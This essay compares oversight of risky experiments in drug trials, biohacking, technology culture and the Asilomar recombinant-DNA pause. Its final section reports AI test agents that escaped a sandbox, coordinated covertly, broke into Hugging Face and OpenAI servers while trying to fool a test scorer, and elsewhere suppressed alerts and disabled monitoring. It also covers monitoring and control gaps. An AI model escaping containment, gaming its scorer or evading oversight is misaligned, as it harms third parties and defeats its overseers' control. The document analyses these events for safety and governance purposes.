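Approved trials can seriously harm participants too. In London in 2006, six healthy men received a new antibody in its first human trial. All six had an immediate inflammatory reaction and became critically ill as several of their organs failed. In Rennes in 2016, a drug trial killed one healthy volunteer and left others with brain damage.

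Hurley concludes that animal and laboratory tests cannot reliably predict whether a drug is safe. A review committee can't know more about a new drug than anyone else, but it can limit how many people are exposed to an unknown danger. All six men in the London trial reacted immediately, so they must have received the drug too close together for the first man's illness to protect the rest. A reviewer could have asked for a longer gap without knowing anything about antibodies, so the reviewers deserve some of the blame. Anyone running an unreviewed trial could also space out the doses, but Halford injected his volunteers in groups.

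These accidents do not show that review is useless, because that would require comparing the rates of harm in reviewed and unreviewed trials, and nobody knows how many unreviewed trials there are. Doctors published accounts of the accidents in London and Rennes, so later investigators could learn from them.

Rushing can also delay a treatment inside the approved system. Unwin and colleagues describe bardoxolone methyl, a kidney drug whose developers moved quickly from promising early results to a trial of more than 2,000 patients. The trial ended early because too many patients had heart problems. Later analysis suggested that the drug caused fluid overload, which small, detailed studies of blood flow might have predicted. The failure cost hundreds of millions of dollars. No committee had required those studies, but skipping them lengthened the drug's path to patients.

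### When skipping review would save lives

A made-up example shows how the speed argument can succeed or fail. Suppose a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, a study has a probability *p* of leading to it, and skipping review would bring the treatment forward by three months. The expected gain is a quarter of 1,000*p*, or 250*p* lives.

Now suppose that the unreviewed study causes two more deaths among its subjects than a reviewed one would. It also adds a 5% chance of a scandal that sets the field back by two years. If the study would have led to the treatment, that setback costs 2,000 lives, so its expected cost is 5% of 2,000*p*, or 100*p*. Skipping review saves lives on balance if

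250*p* > 100*p* + 2, which means *p* > 2/150, or about 1.3%.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Skipping review saves lives if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| The treatment saves 100 lives a year | 13% |
| The treatment saves 10,000 lives a year | 0.13% |
| Ten extra deaths among subjects | 6.7% |
| A 10% chance of the setback | 4% |
| A 15% chance of the setback | never |
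| Review takes 19 days instead of three months | never |
| The setback also delays other treatments worth 200 lives a year | 15% |

The two delays matter most. A 5% chance of losing two years is an expected loss of about five weeks. If review takes less time than that, skipping it leads to more deaths however promising the study is, because the time saved is less than the expected loss. The threshold for *p* only matters when review is slower. The 18.8-day board is therefore an important result, and reformers who can make review that quick have a better argument than people who want to avoid it.

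The 5% figure is invented, however, and nobody has measured how often an unreviewed experiment sets back a field. Someone who thinks scandals do little lasting damage could put it at 0.5%, and then even a four-day review would take longer than the expected setback.

The extra deaths matter much less if committees rarely prevent any. Astral Codex Ten's estimate implies a tiny number of prevented deaths per trial, which would lower the threshold to nearly zero. But the estimate is an average over ordinary studies by researchers who still answer to a hospital and its lawyers. A few reckless studies could account for most of the harm that review prevents, and people planning one have the strongest reason to avoid review.

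Researchers also have to estimate *p* for their own idea. Unwin and colleagues give a drug entering its first human trial about a 14% chance of approval, and few approved drugs save 1,000 lives a year. Suppose a researcher believes that *p* is 5% when it is really 0.5%. He expects skipping review to save a net 5.5 lives, but the true expected result is a net loss of 1.25. If many researchers judge this separately, those who go ahead will tend to be the ones who most overestimate their chances. An outside reviewer has no stake in the idea and can correct the estimate if they examine the science.

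Self-experimentation is easier to defend in one respect, because a researcher who is the only subject can cause at most one extra death, his own, and he may accept that risk for himself. But the three months count only if his result replaces a step that someone would otherwise have to take, and a result from one person, or from a trial without a comparison group, seldom does. Halford's investors made his company seek FDA approval after the St. Kitts trial, so skipping review there seems to have saved it little time.

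## How the norm took hold in technology communities

People skip review partly to save time, but also because others around them do it and admire those who do. Speed can't fully explain why some communities make a point of it, since skipping review often saves less time than people expect.

A shared habit is not enough to make a norm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). Most people brush their teeth every morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm when they expect others to follow it and believe others approve of doing so. Other philosophers emphasise that a norm gives members of a group grounds to praise and blame one another, so following it can come to express their identity.

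Members can be wrong about what their peers think. In one study, every landlord interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A community of experimenters might likewise contain many people who would welcome a safety committee but assume that their peers would despise one.

### From the open internet to a manifesto

Engineers have long quoted Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral, who said "It's easier to ask forgiveness than it is to get permission." In a 2017 talk posted on the blog Technology Liberation Front, the policy analyst Adam Thierer said she was probably speaking about bosses and overseers in general. He added that nobody seems to know who coined the phrase "permissionless innovation".

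The internet became the best example of the idea. Its basic protocols, the shared rules computers use to exchange data, move packets between addresses regardless of what they contain. Someone can write software for a new service, put it on a connected computer and invite people to use it without the approval of whoever runs the network. Vint Cerf, who helped design the protocols, wrote in *Keep the Internet free and open* (2012) that he and his colleagues had wanted an open standard since 1973, partly so that many people could contribute.

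Earlier that year, *Keep the Internet open* (Cerf, 2012) had credited "permissionless innovation" with the internet's extraordinary economic growth. Cerf, then Google's chief internet evangelist, was arguing against proposals to give a United Nations agency power over the network, some of which came from governments that censored it. He was defending free expression and software, and he credited the universities, companies, civil society groups and voluntary standards bodies that ran the internet together.

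Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) turned the phrase into a general doctrine. Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that governments should allow experiments by default unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society. He wanted to extend this freedom beyond information technology to physical things such as drones, smart cars and wearable health monitors. He also criticised the FDA for ordering 23andMe to stop marketing its $99 home genetic test. The agency authorised some of the company's health tests a few years later.

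Thierer's strongest argument is that people don't see the benefits a ban prevents. He writes that rules prohibited commercial use of the internet until 1989. In 1982 a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit over the internet's predecessor was "both anti-social and illegal". The people who made these rules probably meant well and could not imagine online shops or search engines. Only after the ban ended could people see what it had prevented. Similarly, a regulator who approves a bad medicine will hear from its victims, but one who blocks a good medicine won't hear from the patients it would have saved, because they never learn that it existed.

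Thierer also argues that officials can't judge an invention by its uses when nobody, including the inventor, knows what those will be. He says people find out by trying things, and usually adapt to new technology through changed habits, social pressure and ordinary lawsuits. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict an experiment.

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that any slowdown of AI "will cost lives" and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". He lists the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the ideas he considers enemies, though he says his enemies are not bad people. He praises courage, "leaps into the unknown" and rebellion against the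 status quo.

Thierer asked governments to change a legal default, while Andreessen told his readers what to admire and what to be ashamed of, which is closer to stating a norm. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he would have made a powerful case about the risks of slowing down if he had left out the list of enemies. Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one, and says he is not a utopian. Meyer's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023) disputes both claims. The manifesto counts only the deaths that delay causes, but if those deaths count against the people who delayed a technology, the deaths a technology causes should count against the people who rushed it. Andreessen's firm still promotes the essay, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted a podcast episode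 about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

### What "correct it later" assumes

Fixing problems as they appear works well when they appear quickly, do limited damage and can be undone. Software problems often meet these conditions. If an update breaks an app, users complain within hours and the company can restore the old version.

Releasing a product and fixing problems later may not work for a drug. Suppose that 10,000 people a month start taking a product that gives one user in a hundred a serious illness five years later. When the first cases appear, 600,000 people will have taken it, and about 6,000 of them will fall ill even if the seller stops that day. Withdrawing the drug protects only people who haven't yet taken it, and someone must first connect the illness to a product taken five years earlier. An engineered virus that spreads between people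 would be worse, because no seller could withdraw it.

Goldfus adds in *Permissionless Innovation* that new technologies now arrive faster than anyone can study their effects, so regulators are always reacting too late. Her example is online tracking, which companies built into almost everything before most users knew it existed. She also thinks the doctrine confuses means with ends. Thierer values innovation because it raises living standards, and she replies that higher living standards matter only if they help people live well. This is a fair point about gadgets and advertising, but weaker when applied to a cancer patient who wants a drug sooner.

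The argument about unseen costs can also be made in favor of review, because the injuries that review prevents are unseen too. The ban on internet commerce was not a safety rule, so the benefits of lifting it are weak evidence about the effects of lifting review of experiments on people.

Thierer concedes that the doctrine of permissionless innovation is vague. In his 2017 talk, he said that people who invoke it don't always define it, rarely want to abolish any law or agency, and often mean little more than "don't rush to regulate". He also found the precautionary principle vague, because its many versions don't specify when to take precautions or how to weigh their drawbacks. In its strict form, that principle would hold back an invention until its developers proved it harmless. He thinks both sides lack an agreed definition of harm.

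Thierer's definition allows restrictions where there is a compelling case of serious harm. A strict reader could use it to stop William Halford from injecting strangers with a live herpes virus, while a lenient reader could say that nobody had yet shown any harm. Thierer expects informal rules, such as industry codes and negotiated best practices, to fill this gap, but he admits that people on both sides worry about whether anyone can enforce them.

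### What spreads the norm

Public demonstrations teach people a norm by showing both that others do something and that others approve of it. Viewers of Jo Zayner's livestreamed injection could see the act and the audience's approval. People rarely broadcast precautions such as meeting with a safety adviser, so the most visible members of a community are likely to be the least cautious.

Some investors reward defiance directly. *What We Look for in Founders* (Graham, 2010) lists "naughtiness" among the qualities that Graham's start-up programme, Y Combinator, wanted in applicants. He meant delight in breaking rules, "but not rules that matter". Sam Altman, a former participant who now runs OpenAI, suggested asking applicants about a time when they had beaten a system to their advantage, and Graham wrote that this became one of the questions his team focused on most. Graham clearly didn't want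 dishonest founders, and plenty of rules deserve to be broken, but founders have to decide which rules matter, often before anyone knows what those rules protect against, and they have a financial reason to decide that the rules in their way don't. Peter Thiel invested in Halford's company after the St. Kitts trial, so other researchers could see that breaking the rules had not put investors off.

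Breaking or bending rules can also be a business strategy. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use that term for companies whose business plans depend on changing the law. Such companies operate in legal grey areas, try to grow "too big to ban" and mobilise their customers politically. Uber, for example, rallied riders and drivers against local transport rules. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), an article in a University of Chicago law journal, identifies overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback in this behaviour. This argument works for taxi rides because a passenger knows within minutes whether the service is good and can tell a politician. Someone who injects an unapproved peptide may never find out whether it worked, so the product's popularity is much weaker evidence that the rule against it was wrong.

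Founder stories add glamour to the norm. Daniel Grushkin, who led the first survey of do-it-yourself biologists, told Vice in *For the Most Part, DIY Biologists Are Not Working on Creating Pandemics* that the image of biologists in garages came from computing, especially stories about Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak. Eireiner (2025), in *Make your own laboratory*, found that Canadian do-it-yourself biologists embraced the garage story and talked openly about their home laboratories, while some in Germany and Britain avoided the subject. The stories also mislead, because people rarely tell them about garages where nothing happened and because a failed computer hurt nobody.

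Some experimenters have moved their work to places with looser regulation, and each move makes the next one look more normal. At a 2019 conference in Las Vegas, Zayner suggested that experimenters working with patients might consider countries with less government oversight, according to *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023). Phil Kennedy and Halford had already gone to Belize and St. Kitts, and Minicircle later chose Próspera.

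### The scientists who paused

Forty years before Thierer's book, molecular biologists had to decide whether to seek permission, and they chose caution. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed that part of the work because colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a simple way to put foreign genes into bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources.

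In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until the risks were clearer. These were giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. No law required the pause, and Cohen and Boyer were giving up some of their head start in the field. Scientists around the world appear to have complied.

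In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. Most were biologists, but the organisers also invited lawyers and journalists. Some of the scientists wanted no restrictions, and the lawyers reminded them that they might be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill. The final statement kept the most dangerous experiments on hold and let the rest resume, with precautions that grew stricter as the estimated risk rose. The precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

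The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Institutions that took NIH money had to set up biosafety committees, and a national committee advised on the riskiest work. An institutional review board protects the people in a study, but these committees acted before an experiment started to protect third parties, from laboratory cleaners to the whole population.

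Asilomar had obvious faults. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and most of those who set the rules wanted to do the research. City councillors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, thought outsiders should have a say, and in 1976 they halted the riskier experiments in the city for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. Laypeople could evidently do external review of a highly technical subject, though it took them months.

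The rules also slowed some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to use a high-security British military laboratory to work with the human insulin gene. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, got bacteria to make human insulin first, partly because it used chemically made DNA that the guidelines did not cover.

By the end of the decade NIH was loosening the guidelines, and no known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA research. Some scientists concluded that the fears had been exaggerated. The early safety record can't show whether they were right, because the precautions may have prevented accidents. The continued safety after NIH relaxed the guidelines is better evidence that most of the experiments had never been very dangerous. But the biologists could not have known that in 1974, and their pause lasted only seven months. Overly strict rules can also be loosened later,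 provided that someone keeps reviewing them.

### Rules that biohackers wrote for themselves

Do-it-yourself biologists drew on both traditions. In 2010 Meredith Patterson presented a *Biopunk Manifesto*, which built on an earlier manifesto by programmers who opposed government control of cyberspace, at a conference on "outlaw biology". According to *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, Patterson claimed a right to do research "under one's own direction" and dismissed the precautionary principle as "a paternalistic attempt to silence researchers". But Patterson also wrote that biopunks take responsibility for their research and know that it may affect the people around them.

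A year later, leaders of the movement wrote two codes of ethics at meetings organised by the website DIYbio.org and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) reproduces both drafts. Each calls for openness, safe practices and peaceful purposes. The American draft ends with a line praising tinkering, which "leads to insight". The European draft has no such line but tells members to listen to people's concerns, remain accountable and "Know you don't know everything."

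Neither code mentions consent, self-experimentation or asking anyone for approval. They also predate cheap gene editing, and not everyone in the movement signed them. Zayner's injection would probably have met their standard of openness, because thousands of people could watch it.

Community laboratories, where members share equipment and pay dues, have much firmer rules. At Genspace in Brooklyn, the directors assess each new member's project for safety and consult a committee of professors and biosafety officers when a project is beyond their expertise. BioCurious in California trains everyone who works at its benches, whatever their qualifications. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* reports that the BioCurious safety committee reviews requests to use organisms that are not on an approved list, and can change or reject the design of an experiment. These checks are a form of prior review,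 set up by members of a movement known for avoiding it. They cover only work done in the laboratory, however, so a member whose project is rejected can still do it at home.

### What members do and believe

Grushkin and colleagues surveyed the movement between January and March 2013 and received 359 replies, perhaps a tenth of its members. Most of the experiments were modest. In the previous two years, 45% of respondents had added a gene to bacteria, but only 13% had synthesised a gene. About 6% had worked with organisms or cells that need more than the most basic safety precautions. Only 8% worked exclusively at home, and 73% leaned towards sharing their work openly.

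Three quarters of the respondents opposed additional government oversight at the time, but only 57% opposed it for the future. Of the 43% who accepted it, some thought that do-it-yourself laboratories should face the same rules as universities and companies, and others wanted regulation to depend on what the technology could do. One suggested new rules if people became able to make the polio virus genome at home.

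These answers show more caution than the famous cases suggest, but the survey probably overstates it. Grushkin and colleagues recruited people through the DIYbio.org message board, shared laboratories and community leaders, so people who worked alone were less likely to hear about it. The survey's list of experiments included testing oneself for a gene but not injecting oneself. Respondents who opposed "additional" oversight may have been content with existing rules, or unaware of them.

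The authorities may also have encouraged some of the caution. Mehlman and colleagues report that FBI agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 because they suspected dangerous chemicals. The FBI later switched to outreach, sending observers to meetings and paying for safety training. Jason Bobe, a co-founder of DIYbio.org, joked in 2010 that its mailing list was 30% spammers and the rest law enforcement.

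Eireiner found national differences when she interviewed 23 do-it-yourself biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany between 2020 and 2022. The German groups emphasised precaution, as German regulators do, while the British admired the looser American rules. Canada's public health agency had hosted national meetings for the movement, and Canadian members had built lasting relationships with regulators. Eireiner warns that she probably reached the more outgoing and better-connected members. Her interviews suggest that biohackers' attitudes depend partly on how their governments treat them.

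Neither study asked members what they thought their peers believed, so nobody knows whether cautious biohackers wrongly think they are alone, as the landlords did. If they do, telling them that 43% of respondents would accept future oversight might change more minds than another FDA warning.

Mehlman and colleagues want the movement to keep governing itself, partly because the FDA could never inspect thousands of homes. They propose a community-run review board and an ethical duty to report rogue experiments, which would make it shameful to keep quiet about a reckless colleague. Terri Warren refused to help Halford with his trial in St. Kitts, but he ran it anyway. A community board would have had no legal power over him either, though it could have warned his volunteers before they traveled.

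## Who reviews a risky experiment at an AI company

Biohackers can ignore a community review board because it has no power over them. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems, often called frontier models, should find it easier to control their experiments, since they employ safety staff and their managers can cancel a project. But in July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran a test that needed nobody's permission and ended with its models breaking into another company's servers.

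A risky AI experiment is a training run, test or internal use of a model that could plausibly harm people outside the laboratory. The researchers who run one rarely face more danger than anyone else, so unlike Phil Kennedy, they can't defend it by saying they took the risk themselves.

### From the decision to train to the release

OpenAI's steps are the easiest to follow, partly because the July incident forced the company to explain them. After its leaders decide to train a new model, the *Preparedness Framework* determines when safeguards are required, using two levels of dangerous ability. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level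 also needs them during development.

An internal panel of senior OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board of directors can reverse that decision. Everyone involved in this prior review works for OpenAI or sits on its board, so none of it is external. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, recommends taking away the leadership's power to override the panel.

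Once training begins, only employees can notice a problem. In its September post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It hopes these documents will develop into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration and is still working on the rules. The rules would add a checkpoint during training, but the company would be assessing its own safety argument.

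The next experiments are tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The results help determine which level a model has reached, so the company has to run some of these tests before it knows how dangerous the model is. It may also remove safeguards, since it learns little about a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. Researchers who give a new drug to people for the first time have a similar problem, but in the United States the FDA and an ethics committee review their plan first.

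OpenAI sometimes publishes the results of these tests. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. The models that broke out of their test in July had therefore not been rated Critical, and the framework's rule about safeguards during development did not apply to them.

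### Who tests a model before employees use it

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work before, or without, releasing it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has twice asked companies whether outsiders finished testing a model before or after broad internal deployment, meaning many teams had access to it for normal use.

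Answers in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey included "before", "after" and "partial". "Partial" meant that outsiders had finished tests beforehand for hacking, scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) and situational awareness (how much a model can tell about its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it). In 2026 OpenAI answered "after", and at least one other company answered "before". The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

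The companies also set themselves very different rules. In 2025 one had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another required the same risk management effort as for a public release. The companies reported this themselves, and the least careful ones may not have replied. In 2026 only five of the nine companies replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. Elon Musk's xAI, which had replied in 2025, did not.

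OpenAI's 2026 reply to the Future of Life Institute shows that it understood why internal use matters. The company said that strong hacking ability could remove a key obstacle to a model copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research. It also described a system that monitored its standard internal coding agents, which write and run software for employees, and raised an alert when an agent seemed to depart from its user's intentions. A month after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, OpenAI's models escaped from a test that this kind of monitoring did not cover.

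An outsider who finds a danger after broad internal deployment can still influence the release, but by then many employees have used the model, and it may have had access to the company's own systems. Outside testers also work on terms the company sets, including caps on how many queries they may send.

The version of a model that outsiders test may differ slightly from the one customers get. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to its Gemini 3.1 Pro model after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the published summary. At least two other companies said they released exactly the version they had tested.

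It is often unclear who could stop a release that the chief executive wants. The Future of Life Institute could not identify a body inside Google DeepMind with that power. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of the company's own danger thresholds to deployment decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

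If a company found a model too dangerous to release, people outside the company might not find out. In the survey, at least one company had no written policy of notifying the authorities in that case, and at least one other required prompt disclosure to a regulator. Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with governments where this would help safety, which leaves the decision to the company.

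### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. In July it tested one of them and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, on ExploitGym, a set of problems in which a model must find a way to break into a piece of software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they will need on release. OpenAI ran this test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, in an environment that was supposed to keep the models off the internet.

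After the models got out, hundreds of agents, which are copies of a model that act on computers by themselves, attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some copied private test material into a public dataset. Agents also took over part of an application run by a customer of another company, Modal. They then attacked OpenAI itself, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

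Nobody is known to have suffered physical harm, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face, a third party, had to repair its systems and publish an account of the damage.

Hugging Face also discovered the attack before OpenAI did. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down on its own. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, worried about its own data. On 19 July an internal alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's systems. On 20 July OpenAI's staff connected this activity to the attack, and the company admitted responsibility the next day.

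OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, which it was not supposed to do. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, the company's security staff opened an incident, closed some of the security holes and let the tests resume. The leaders handling that incident could have stopped the tests, but they did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

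The company also had a monitoring tool that would probably have worked. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons about a task, and already covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but staff had not switched them on for this test. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The need for a realistic test does not excuse the omission. Measuring how well a model can hack may require turning off its refusals, but monitoring the model does not make the measurement less accurate as long as the monitor's alerts do not feed back into the model's training.

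In its summary, OpenAI does not say who approved the test or the decision to run it with weaker safeguards, and it mentions no outside review of the plan. The evaluation seems to have been routine, so perhaps nobody thought it needed special approval. Some of the clearest recorded objections came from the agents. A few declined to join in, and one wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical".

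OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It now requires monitoring of chains of thought in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack. At an even pace over two and a half days, the agents would have taken about 140 every half hour, so the new rule would limit the damage but not prevent it.

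### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to investigate: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. Because there was so much material, they had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

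The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, rather than trying to steal the answers, as early accounts had said. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the agents' reason for attacking.

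OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. That left out the warning in late May, the later attack on OpenAI's systems and the company's response. So METR could report in detail on how the agents behaved but not on how OpenAI had supervised them. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report also omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. METR says it disclosed any important removals in the report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its researchers admit they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would not depend on companies' invitations.

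### Incidents at other companies

Other companies have had similar failures. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic said in July that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic disclosed this after OpenAI had admitted its own part in the Hugging Face attack. Meta has also disclosed that a model reached beyond its test environment, according to the computer security researcher Thorsten Holz, writing in *Science*. In April, according to KQED, a researcher had asked Anthropic's Mythos model, then unfinished, to escape from a sealed-off system and send a message. The model did so, then went further than asked by finding a way to the wider internet.

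The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model. That model had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the investigations.

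Outsiders can't tell from these disclosures which company is safest, because a company that monitors its tests closely will find more escapes, and one that reports them will look worse than one that keeps quiet. Reports of harm from peptides have the same weakness.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, the state alleges, OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety.

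The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other victims, including foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. It says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control. In the July experiments alone, it launched tens of thousands of agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, the state could not get those details even with legal powers that METR lacked.

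The two sides differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, it realised only after Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's published account says that it learned from an internal alert on 19 July and then notified Hugging Face. Either way, the agents had stopped attacking Hugging Face days before OpenAI found out.

Bonta wants the court to declare OpenAI's practices a public nuisance and order the company to change them and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The suit also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He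 pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

Pusateri is right that the problem is widespread, as the incidents at Anthropic and Meta show. That is a reason to apply the same rules to every laboratory, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care in July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Other states began earlier. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers. It says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the model that led the attack was an internal one the company never meant to release.

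### When OpenAI's own review stopped something

Internal review can work. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. The *Journal* reported that Astra was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

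This was a costly decision for a company in a fierce race, and no law required it. It is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can override a launch date. But the review was of a product, and OpenAI had already trained and tested the model by then. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been able to escape from its test environment, shelving it in September would have been too late.

OpenAI has also stopped work at earlier stages. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. It also kept many research projects on Astra and on hacking paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI took these steps after its agents broke into Hugging Face and it began to suspect that Astra's hacking ability was Critical. It said the steps were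 part of a wider tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach.

It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's own reviewers, rather than outside pressure, influenced its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. By then, the company had already had to explain the attack in public, and at least one state had issued a subpoena. Its safety organisation was also somewhat unsettled. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

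### What the law requires

No American or European law requires AI companies to get approval from a regulator or ethics committee before they train or test a general-purpose model. Existing rules and agreements mostly call for companies to publish their policies, report some incidents and let governments examine models shortly before release.

| Rule | Legal force in late 2026 | What it covers before release |
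|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Summaries of companies' own assessments of internal use, and reports of some incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Reports of the same kinds of incident |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | Notice of very large models; most research and testing is exempt |
| Agreements with the US testing centre CAISI | Voluntary | Government tests of models that companies submit |
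| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary on paper | Government access up to 30 days before release |

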